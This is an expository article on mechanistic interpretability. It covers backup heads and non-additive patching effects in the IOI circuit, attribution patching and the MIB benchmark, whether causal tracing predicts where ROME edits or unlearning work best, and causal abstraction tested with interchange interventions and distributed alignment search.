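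The responses were roughly linear. Of 81 later directions that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were brakes, meaning that they counteracted the neurons. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were brakes. Ahmad and colleagues had selected directions whose outputs concern truth and falsity, so the proportion of brakes may differ elsewhere in the network.

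Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The choice of score may explain part of the difference. Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between the "true" and "false" logits, and enlarging a gap of 5 by 2 per cent adds only 0.1.

Another recent measurement suggests that reduced suppression explains only part of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL and found 0.97 logits of repair. Known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing less, the net response of all other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51, and rescaling accounted for the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 could still include the effect of suppressing components that nobody has identified.

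Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both patterns in the IOI circuit. Replacing the output of the negative head L10H7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25. After the name movers are removed, the same replacement lowers it by 0.27, so the head now supports the right answer instead of opposing it. Removing the name movers also increases the contribution of the backup head L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they may have been copying "Mary" even before the removal. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by how much they contributed after the removal, and this criterion would also select heads whose contribution had not changed.

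### Why the effects do not add up

Compensation affects noising and denoising differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both for every head, using 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in which the corrupted version has three unrelated names. The interaction in the last column is the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

| Head | Class | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
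| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

L9H9 is the most important head by denoising. Restoring it in the corrupted run, where nothing else supplies "Mary", adds 2.575 to the logit difference. Removing it from the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because other heads also copy the name and the negative heads suppress it less when L9H9 is gone. The sign of L9H6's measured contribution depends on the test, since restoring it and removing it both help the right answer.

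The heads that detect the repetition show the opposite pattern. L5H5 helps the model avoid "John", which matters a lot in the clean run. In the corrupted run there is no "Mary" for the name movers to copy, so a clean signal about which name to avoid helps little. The values in either column therefore can't be added up to get the circuit's behaviour.

The separate effects of two groups of heads may not add up to their joint effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their corrupted values, the logit difference fell by 4.75 on average. Replacing the other 118 heads alone reduced it by 1.44, but replacing all 144 reduced it by only 3.68, which is 2.5 less than the sum of the two separate effects. The other heads help the model while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced. For 860 of the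 1,000 pairs, replacing all the heads reduced the logit difference less than replacing only the circuit heads.

Adding up noising effects counts the same loss twice when two heads form a chain, because breaking either link is enough to cause it. For example, the separate effects of L8H6 and L5H5 add up to 2.30, but removing both has an effect of about 1.79. The joint effect is smaller than the sum for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repetition.

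Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the opposite in the greater-than task, where removing two MLPs together caused a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. The loss was 0.374 when the layer 1 MLP was removed and 0.517 when the layer 2 MLP was removed, but 1.107 when both were removed. Earlier work had described the first few MLPs mostly as a chain, and nobody had tested them in pairs.

Removing several components together can have a large effect even if they don't compensate for each other. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed 21 heads together in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that takes images as well as text. In 85.5 per cent of the cases where this flipped the answer, removing any one of the heads would not have flipped it. Each head still shifted the logits, but not far enough by itself. This pattern could arise even if the heads' effects on the logits simply added up, because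 an answer flips only when the total crosses a threshold.

The obvious remedy is to test heads in groups, but 26 heads form 325 pairs and more than 67 million possible sets. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already had an idea of which heads belonged together.

### States that one-at-a-time patching never reaches

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why fitting a model to single-component results can fail to replace testing groups of components, even with perfect data.

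Take two heads, A and B, where B reads A's output, and describe each output by a single number, $a$ and $b$. Both are 0 in the clean run, and B normally computes $b = 2a$. Now consider two proposals for how the answer's score $y$ depends on the heads:

$$y = b \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = b + a(b - 2a)$$

If the experimenter sets A to 1, B recomputes to 2 and both formulas give 2. If the experimenter sets B to 3, A stays at 0 and both formulas give 3. The formulas agree whenever the experimenter sets only one head, because setting A always leaves $b - 2a = 0$ and setting B always leaves $a = 0$. They disagree only if the experimenter sets both heads. With A at 1 and B at 3, the first formula gives 3 and the second gives 4.

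Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single-head patching can miss in this way. Suppose the score is a polynomial of degree three or less in the heads' outputs. With two heads, it has 10 coefficients. Patching one head at a time tests only points on two straight lines that cross at the clean state. A cubic along a line has four coefficients, but the two lines share their value at the crossing, so the data can determine only 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 quantities. The other 3 of the 10 dimensions, or 30 per cent, remain undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and the data can determine only 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 quantities, which leaves 71.4 per cent of the dimensions undetermined.

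These figures apply to idealised connections, where B's output is a linear function of A's. If the connection includes normalisation, only terms of degree five or more can go undetected, and if it is a simple softmax, no polynomial term can. Real transformers contain both, so one-at-a-time patching should give weak evidence about some interactions rather than none.

Kadu and colleagues found this in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each run using a pair of attention layers. Patching one layer at a time always detected a cubic term to some extent, but they could work out from the connection between the two layers which interaction this would make hard to detect. In 171 of the runs, this interaction was more than ten times as large in mean square when they patched both layers together as when they patched them separately, or at least three times as large in typical size. They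 analysed the runs after inspecting the data, and many runs share prompts. The result concerns how visible such an interaction would be and doesn't show that the models contain one.

To find out whether an interaction is there, the experimenter has to set both heads. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when A's output is $u$ and B's is $v$, with 0 standing for the clean output of either head. The four-point test compares B's effect after a change to A with its effect before:

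$$T = [Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0)] - [Y(0, v) - Y(0, 0)]$$

This has the same form as the interaction between a component and the rest of the model, but for two chosen heads. If $T$ is zero, B's effect carries over unchanged.

Kadu and colleagues ran the test on the connection from S-inhibition heads to name movers in the IOI circuit, and the result was reassuring. In the median run, $T$ was 2.62 per cent of the name mover's typical effect. The largest deviation within a run had a median of 17.4 per cent. They then preregistered two size limits and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The results stayed within both limits for all eight templates. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of those heads' values were too close to numerical noise. Kadu and colleagues therefore still call the finding exploratory.

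The test also leaves out the main effect S-inhibition heads are supposed to have, which is changing where the name movers attend. It fixes the name mover's output at a chosen value, so the S-inhibition head can't change it. The result shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively once both have been written. The interactions are much larger when later heads can respond to earlier ones. Removing L8H6, for example, halves the effect of the negative head L10H7, from 1.25 to 0.62. Most of the non-additivity in this circuit may come from heads changing what other heads write, rather than from how the model combines their outputs at the end.

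### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the process with an algorithm that works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn, and discards those whose effect is below a threshold. The algorithm still needs at least one run of the model for every connection, which takes too much compute for large models.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If a component's activation is $h$ on one prompt and $h'$ on the other, the estimate of its patching effect is

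$$Y(h') - Y(h) \approx (h' - h)^{\top} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h}$$

where the gradient $\partial Y / \partial h$ says how fast the score changes as the activation starts to move. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components, so the cost hardly depends on how many there are.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate, which fails badly where the model is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 6 higher than the second's on one prompt and 6 lower on the other. The attention weight on the first token drops from 0.998 to 0.002. But at the starting point, the gradient of that weight with respect to the difference in attention scores is only about 0.0025. Multiplying this by the change of −12 gives an estimated drop of 0.03, when the real drop is nearly 1.

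Integrated gradients, a common improvement, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, which requires several passes instead of one. In this example, five evenly spaced points are enough to estimate a drop of 1.00.

A better estimate doesn't help if the quantity itself is the wrong one. Gong and colleagues tested how well several scores find the eight backup heads in the IOI circuit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

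| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Removing each head in turn | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.581 |
| AtP*, a refined form of attribution patching | 0.665 |
| Change in each head's effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| The same comparison, estimated with AtP* | 0.938 |

The exact measurement in the first row does no better than its approximations because the backups have little effect in the intact model. When the comparison includes the damaged model, the gradient estimate works almost as well as the exact measurement. For this purpose, the choice of states to compare mattered far more than the accuracy of the approximation.

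The circuit-localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced, compares such methods on common tasks. Each method ranks the model's components or connections. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked fraction $k$, removes the rest, and measures the faithfulness $f$ of what remains, where 1 means that the circuit performs like the full model. It then combines the results over all circuit sizes into two scores:

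$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means the method finds components that help the model perform the task. A low CMD means its circuits behave like the full model, neither worse nor better. *MIB* found that attribution methods and methods that use optimisation to learn which components to keep did best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, an alternative to integrated gradients, on *MIB*'s Llama 3.1 tasks and reported that it works well for both single neurons and connections between heads and MLPs.

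*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding harmful components. If a method ranks the negative name movers near the top because their effects are large, its small circuits will include them and perform poorly. Both scores also measure only faithfulness, so a method can do well without finding any backup heads. On faithfulness alone, the simplified IOI circuit, which has no backup or negative heads, would beat the full circuit of 26 heads.

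## Does finding where a fact is carried tell us where to edit it?

Causal tracing became famous partly because it seemed to have a practical use. If a trace finds the site where a model retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, changing the weights there should change the model's output about where the Space Needle is. Meng and colleagues based an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this inference and took the method's success as further evidence that the trace was right.

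### Writing a fact into one matrix

ROME changes a single matrix $W$, the second matrix of one middle-layer MLP. Meng and colleagues treat it as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. The key $k$ is the long vector that enters $W$, and the value $v$ is the vector that comes out, so $Wk \approx v$ for every stored pair. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, the edit has to make the Space Needle's key return a different value:

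1. Find the key. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "The Space Needle", record the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token, and take the average, $k_*$.
2. Find the value. Without changing any weights, search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the building remains a tower.
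3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. For any key $k$, the edited matrix returns

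$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

For the Space Needle's own key, the fraction is 1, so the output is exactly $v_*$. For any other key, the fraction is the share of the change that its output also receives. If keys had only two entries, $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ were (1, 0), the output for the key (0, 1) would receive none of the change and the output for (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60 per cent of it.

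The edits worked well. On 10,000 facts from a standard test set, GPT-2 XL gave the inserted answer to a rephrased question 88 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent before the edits, and its accuracy on unrelated facts did not fall. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote about him working with a fellow physician. It still wrongly described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

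Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the last subject token. Edits in the middle layers carried over best to other wordings, with a peak at layer 18, close to the peak in the MLPs' tracing effects around layer 17. They concluded that they understood both where the model stores facts and how it stores them.

This comparison is between two averages, so it doesn't show whether the trace of a particular fact helps to choose the layer for editing that fact.

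### Testing the link one fact at a time

Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited each one with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability $P$ of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

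The tracing effect at each layer was the largest recovery at any token position from restoring five adjacent MLPs, as a fraction of the total effect.

If causal tracing shows where to edit a fact, edits at a given layer should score higher for facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, so edits tended to score slightly lower when the effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects far from layer 6, yet edits at layer 6 scored 99 per cent on average.

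Hase and colleagues also used regressions to predict the score of each edit. The first uses only the layer, so it predicts the average score at that layer for all 652 facts. It explains 94.7 per cent of the variance in scores. The second also uses each fact's tracing effect, so its predictions can differ between facts at the same layer, and it explains 94.8 per cent. The tracing effect by itself explains 1.6 per cent.

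ROME scored above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from its failure there. That failure is expected, because ROME writes its new value at the last subject token, and there is no attention after the last MLP to carry it to the end of the prompt. The 94.7 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that the choice among the other layers matters much for this score.

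It also means the trace had little variance left to explain. But this ceiling can't account for the whole result, because the trace added little even when the layer left more variance unexplained. When Hase and colleagues edited one layer by ordinary fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change, the layer explained 75.6 per cent of the variance and the trace added 0.2 percentage points. When they scored ROME on paraphrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9 per cent and the trace added 2.4 points.

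The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localisation method that zeroes activations instead of restoring them. The result also held for the 74 facts for which a trace should be most useful, because their tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

Part of the problem may be that the trace of a single fact changes with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localisation and editing, gives the example of the Eiffel Tower. The trace pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording, although an edit is supposed to hold for all three. A measurement this unstable would correlate poorly with edit success even if there were a real link between where a fact is carried and where it is best edited, and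 it would still not help to choose a layer.

### Making the edit more like the trace

In causal tracing, the subject is noisy and the goal is to restore the right answer, whereas in ROME the subject is clean and the goal is to insert a wrong one. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four other editing problems to test whether tracing results would predict editing success when the two tasks were more alike. They ran each with ROME, with fine-tuning of one or five layers, and with MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads its change over several layers.

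| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Variance the trace adds for ROME | Most it adds for any method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error Injection (the original) | Make a false answer likely | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives under noise | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.0 points | 1.1 points |
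| Fact Forcing | Make the true answer likely despite a noisy subject | 0.3 points | 3.2 points |

Causal tracing did not noticeably help with Fact Erasure, which is perhaps the most surprising result, since knowing where a model stores a fact should help with deleting it. Tracing helped noticeably only with Fact Forcing, which has the same input and goal as a causal trace, and even there the gain of about 3 points appeared only with fine-tuning. Always editing an early or middle layer would still have worked better than following the trace.

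In the variants, changing the target answer or lowering a probability instead of raising it made little difference, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the noisy input creates the link in Fact Forcing. That makes Fact Forcing a poor guide to practice, because nobody needs to edit a model to answer correctly about a scrambled name.

### Why an edit can work where the trace is weak

Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing answer different questions. Researchers use tracing to find where the model carries information about a fact during a computation, and editing to find where a change to the weights would alter the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model has accumulated at earlier or later layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

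The second step of ROME makes this plausible. It searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the rest of the network produce "Paris". This search can succeed at any layer whose output still influences the answer, even if the MLP there normally contributes nothing to the fact. A trace can only restore the vector that the model computed for the original prompt, so it measures the effect of a normal value rather than the most effective value that the search can find.

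Hase and colleagues admit that, under the override hypothesis, it is puzzling that an edit can work at so many layers. Rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so later layers evidently depend on receiving the right information at the right depth. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show that changing part of an activation can produce the expected behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, one that normally has no influence on the output. They link this to rank-one editing and propose it as a more specific explanation for the mismatch between editing and localisation.

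### What the trace still gets right

The result refutes the idea that we can use the trace of a fact to choose which layer to edit. It also removes much of the support that ROME seemed to give the trace, because edits that succeed at nearly every layer can't confirm that the model stores the fact in one particular layer.

The traces may still be right about what the model normally does. Park and Jo, for instance, found the same early site in their four models without editing anything, using both a gradient-based method and MLP knockouts.

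Hase and colleagues also defend the trace as a guide on average. It pointed to the last subject token, and ROME does work better there than at other positions. It also pointed to MLPs, but attention layers can have large tracing effects too, and only separate editing experiments established that MLP weights are the better target. Hase and colleagues note, however, that the evidence about token position comes from averages, and that nobody had checked fact by fact whether the trace predicts the best token. The last subject token may also suit ROME simply because a key taken there reflects the whole name, and so can distinguish the Space Needle from a space station.

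### Random heads that work just as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the reverse question of what a successful edit proves about a location. They reproduced an earlier experiment that used probes to pick 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads, then added a vector to each chosen head's output to make the model's answers more truthful. Editing these heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16.

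This is weaker evidence than it looks that the 16 heads matter for truthfulness, because the heads and the vectors were both chosen from the same activations. A head where the probe did badly would also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads then worked about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but so did editing random sets of 16. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well alone, none of which the probes had ranked highly.

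They chose their heads using probes rather than causal tracing, so the experiment doesn't test how accurate a trace is. It does show that comparing a chosen site with random ones isn't a sufficient control if the edit is weak, because the comparison may measure how well the edit suits each site.

### Removing knowledge instead of changing it

Later work has mostly moved from editing to unlearning, which tries to remove specified information from a trained model and leave the rest intact. Many methods first locate the information in the weights and then update only those weights. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

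In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared three localisation methods with a random choice of the same number of weights. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and questions about fictional authors. The random choice gave the best balance between forgetting the targets and remembering the rest.

The localisation methods might have been inaccurate, so Lee and colleagues controlled where the information was stored. They taught a model the facts it should keep, updating all its weights, and then taught it the facts to be forgotten, updating only a random 10 per cent of the vectors that its MLPs combine to form their outputs. They then ran unlearning either on those vectors or on a different random 10 per cent. Across four unlearning methods and two models, targeting the right vectors made no reliable difference.

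In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also injected synthetic facts into known parts of a model. A localisation score identified those parts almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the part that stored a fact was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Intervening through LoRA, a small set of added weights, was better for 35 of the 36. As with ROME, it mattered where the intervention was made, but where a fact was stored did not predict the best place to intervene.

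In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) report the clearest benefit from localisation. They trained personal details of invented people into randomly scattered weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Given the right weights, a simple unlearning method removed email addresses about as well as the best existing method, with less damage to the model's general ability. The removal also held up better when they fine-tuned the model on other personal data and prompted it 200 times to see whether the addresses came back. For phone numbers and driver's licences, it held up no better than removal by the best existing method.

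Two differences may explain why knowing the weights helped here but not in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Boglioni and colleagues stored the people to be forgotten and the people to be remembered in separate weights, so updating one group's weights could not overwrite the other's. They also tested whether the forgotten information came back, a test that a method can fail even if the model seems to have forgotten. But their method differed from its competitors in both its training objective and its choice of weights, so the comparison does not isolate the value of localisation. A causal trace also could not have located the weights their method relied on, because it can single out a layer and a token position but not individual weights scattered at random through the network.

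A different kind of localisation may be more practical. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited which sport three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters associate with an athlete. They compared edits to the components that causal tracing ranked highest with edits to the "lookup" MLPs, which add the sport to the athlete's representation. They located the lookup MLPs by finding the layers where a probe for the sport suddenly becomes accurate. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the other half's sports after the trace-based edits, but only about 20 per cent after the lookup edits. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

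Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that methods which measure only the effect on the output favour components that extract a fact and put it into words. Editing those components leaves the fact in the earlier layers, where another route can reach it. Their probes supported this by recovering the original sport from the early layers after trace-based edits. However, the relearning result comes from one task. On their other tasks, the models relearned the facts either too easily or hardly at all, whichever components were edited.

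How entangled a model's knowledge is may matter as well as where it is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applies the same three unlearning algorithms to different models, using the same data. Models whose unwanted knowledge is more separate from the rest lose less of the knowledge they should retain.

Even accurate localisation can become outdated as fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. The important components shifted substantially, even for tasks the models had already mastered, and attention shifted much more than MLPs did. Factual knowledge, which is usually traced to MLPs, is therefore a favourable case for localisation, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this is why localisation has seemed to work.

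In response to these problems, Qian and colleagues choose which weights to edit by predicting the effects of the edit, rather than by looking for where the model stores the information. For each group of weights, they calculate how a small step of the actual unlearning procedure, confined to that group, would affect the facts to be forgotten and the behaviour to be kept. They then choose the groups with the best predicted trade-off, and late in training they check whether to replace some of them. On questions about invented authors, this did better on average than ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several of the margins were close to zero. The best weights also depended on the procedure, as the sets chosen for two closely related unlearning objectives overlapped little (a Jaccard index of about 0.14).

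## How can interventions test a whole algorithm?

A trace can show that a vector matters for the answer, and an edit can change the answer, but neither shows what quantity the vector holds. To test that, an experimenter has to propose an algorithm, work out what it would output if one of its intermediate values changed, and check whether the network produces the same output when the vector is changed to match.

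Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and never makes a mistake. (The Stanford AI Lab introduces the method with a similar network.) It might first compute $S = x + y$ and then add $z$, or first compute $y + z$ and then add $x$. Both algorithms give the right answer for every input, so we can't tell from the network's ordinary answers which one it uses.

The experimenter suspects that an activation A holds the intermediate sum. They run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 9), and copy A from the source run into the base run. If A holds $x + y$, the network adds 9 from the source to 3 from the base and should output 12. If A holds $y + z$, it adds 14 from the source to 1 from the base and should output 15.

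This is an interchange intervention. The operation is ordinary activation patching, but each hypothesis predicts a specific answer. A localisation study would show only that A matters, because the answer would move away from 6 whichever hypothesis was true. Causal tracing could even miss A, because it measures how much of the original answer's probability returns. If (4, 5, 9) is the clean input, the original answer is 18. A network that gives nearly all its probability to 12 gives almost none to 18, so restoring A would seem to have no effect.

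One pair of inputs is not enough, however. If A held only $z$, the network would answer 1 + 2 + 9, which is also 12. A source of (2, 4, 7) separates the possibilities:

| What A holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 9) | Answer with source (2, 4, 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 7 |
| $y$ | 9 | 8 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 9 |
| $z$ | 12 | 10 |
| $x + z$ | 15 | 11 |
| $y + z$ | 15 | 12 |
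| All three numbers, or their total | 18 | 13 |

### When an algorithm describes a network

The algorithm is a small causal model in which $x$ and $y$ determine $S$, and $S$ and $z$ determine the answer. It is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly describes the network. In the version that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues develop in *Causal Abstraction*, the experimenter assigns a part of the network to each variable, with a rule that translates the states of that part into values of the variable. The experimenter can then intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate first and make the matching intervention in the algorithm. If both procedures give the same result for every variable and every intervention under consideration, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

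Running the algorithm on each input gives the translation rule, so nobody has to write it by hand. The algorithm sets $S$ to 9 for (4, 5, 9), so the state of A on that input stands for 9. The state of A on (1, 8, 2) also stands for 9, even if it is a different vector, and swapping either state into the same run should have the same effect. But if A had the same state on two inputs with different sums, the abstraction would fail.

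Geiger and colleagues test one case exhaustively. The network receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They set the network's weights by hand to carry out this algorithm. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for swapping the result for one pair, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. The network matched the algorithm in every case.

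Language models have far too many possible inputs for this, so researchers test a sample. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{A \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of base-source pairs $(b, s)$. $N_{A \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer to $b$ with A taken from $s$, $H_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. Using different sources makes the test harder. A network that adds $y + z$ first would have perfect accuracy and still fail almost every test of $S$.

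An IIA score means little without a baseline, because the algorithm often predicts no change, and a swap that does nothing passes every such test. The score is also an average, so 80 per cent might mean that the hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this by splitting the inputs into those where the swaps work and those where they fail, and looking for what distinguishes the two groups. In a toy logic task, repeating this procedure was enough to recover the algorithm from scratch.

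IIA is also weaker than causal abstraction, since it compares only the final answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that the score does not take into account the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and graph.

### Variables that no single neuron holds

The addition example assumes that the experimenter can swap $S$ without disturbing anything else. But a network may mix several variables in the same neurons. Suppose that two neurons hold

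$$h_1 = 0.8S - 0.6z, \qquad h_2 = 0.6S + 0.8z$$

and that the network answers $0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$, which equals $S + z$. The neurons have values (0.6, 4.2) for the base (1, 2, 3) and (1.8, 12.6) for the source (4, 5, 9). Swapping the first neuron gives an answer of 6.24, and swapping the second gives 17.76. Neither is close to 12, though the network does represent $S$.

The solution is to swap along a direction instead of swapping a neuron. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched activation is

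$$\tilde{h} = h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

This takes the source's value along those directions and keeps the base's value along all others. Here $R$ is the single direction (0.8, 0.6). The two activations differ by 6 along it, so the patched activation is (0.6, 4.2) + 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5.4, 7.8). The network then outputs 0.2 × 5.4 + 1.4 × 7.8 = 12.

In a real network nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns it:

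1. Choose an activation, a variable of the algorithm and the number of directions to use. Start with random directions.
2. Swap along these directions for many pairs of inputs, with the network's weights frozen.
3. Use gradient descent to adjust the directions so that the network's answers match the algorithm's.
4. Measure IIA on new pairs.

Unlike a probe, DAS looks for directions where a swap changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, so it avoids picking out information that is present but unused. It also reverses the order of a causal trace, because the experimenter starts with a hypothesis about what the network computes and then looks for where. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

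The original experiments found perfect matches in two tasks. In a task about whether one word entails another, however, the directions that held the entailment variable could be broken down further, into parts that held the identities of the words. In the addition example, this would be like finding that A stores $x$ and $y$ separately and not their sum. Swapping all of A would give 12 whether it stored the sum or the two separate numbers. In a simpler task, judging whether two objects are equal, there was no such breakdown, so the network seemed to represent equality itself.

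Later work has reduced manual searching. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns how many directions a variable needs, which made the method practical for the language model Alpaca. The experimenter still has to choose a layer and position, and *PLOT* (2026) narrows the options with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch.

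*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that DAS is flexible enough to join two directions that the network doesn't normally connect, so high IIA alone doesn't prove that the network uses the variable.

### How well do the methods find known variables?

The second track of the benchmark *MIB* compares ways of locating a variable inside an activation. One of its tasks is two-digit addition, where the hypothesis is that the model carries a one. The base might be 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source 30 + 47, which doesn't. Swapping in the source's carry should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

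Another task, RAVEL, concerns facts about cities. Suppose an experimenter replaces the part of the activation for "Paris" that supposedly holds its country with the same part from "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country of Paris, but still output Europe as its continent. Half the questions are about the swapped attribute and half are about something else, so a swap that has no effect should score around 50 per cent.

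The benchmark's baselines include DAS and four alternatives. Three of these choose from a fixed set of features: the activation's raw dimensions, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A learned mask does the choosing, with the same algorithm as its guide. The fourth swaps the whole vector. These are some of the IIA scores, in per cent, averaged over layers:

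| Variable and model | DAS | Raw dimensions | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 57 | 65 | 56 | 49 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 48 |
| Carried one, Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 52 | 47 | 41 | 35 |
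| Carried one, Gemma 2 2B | 31 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

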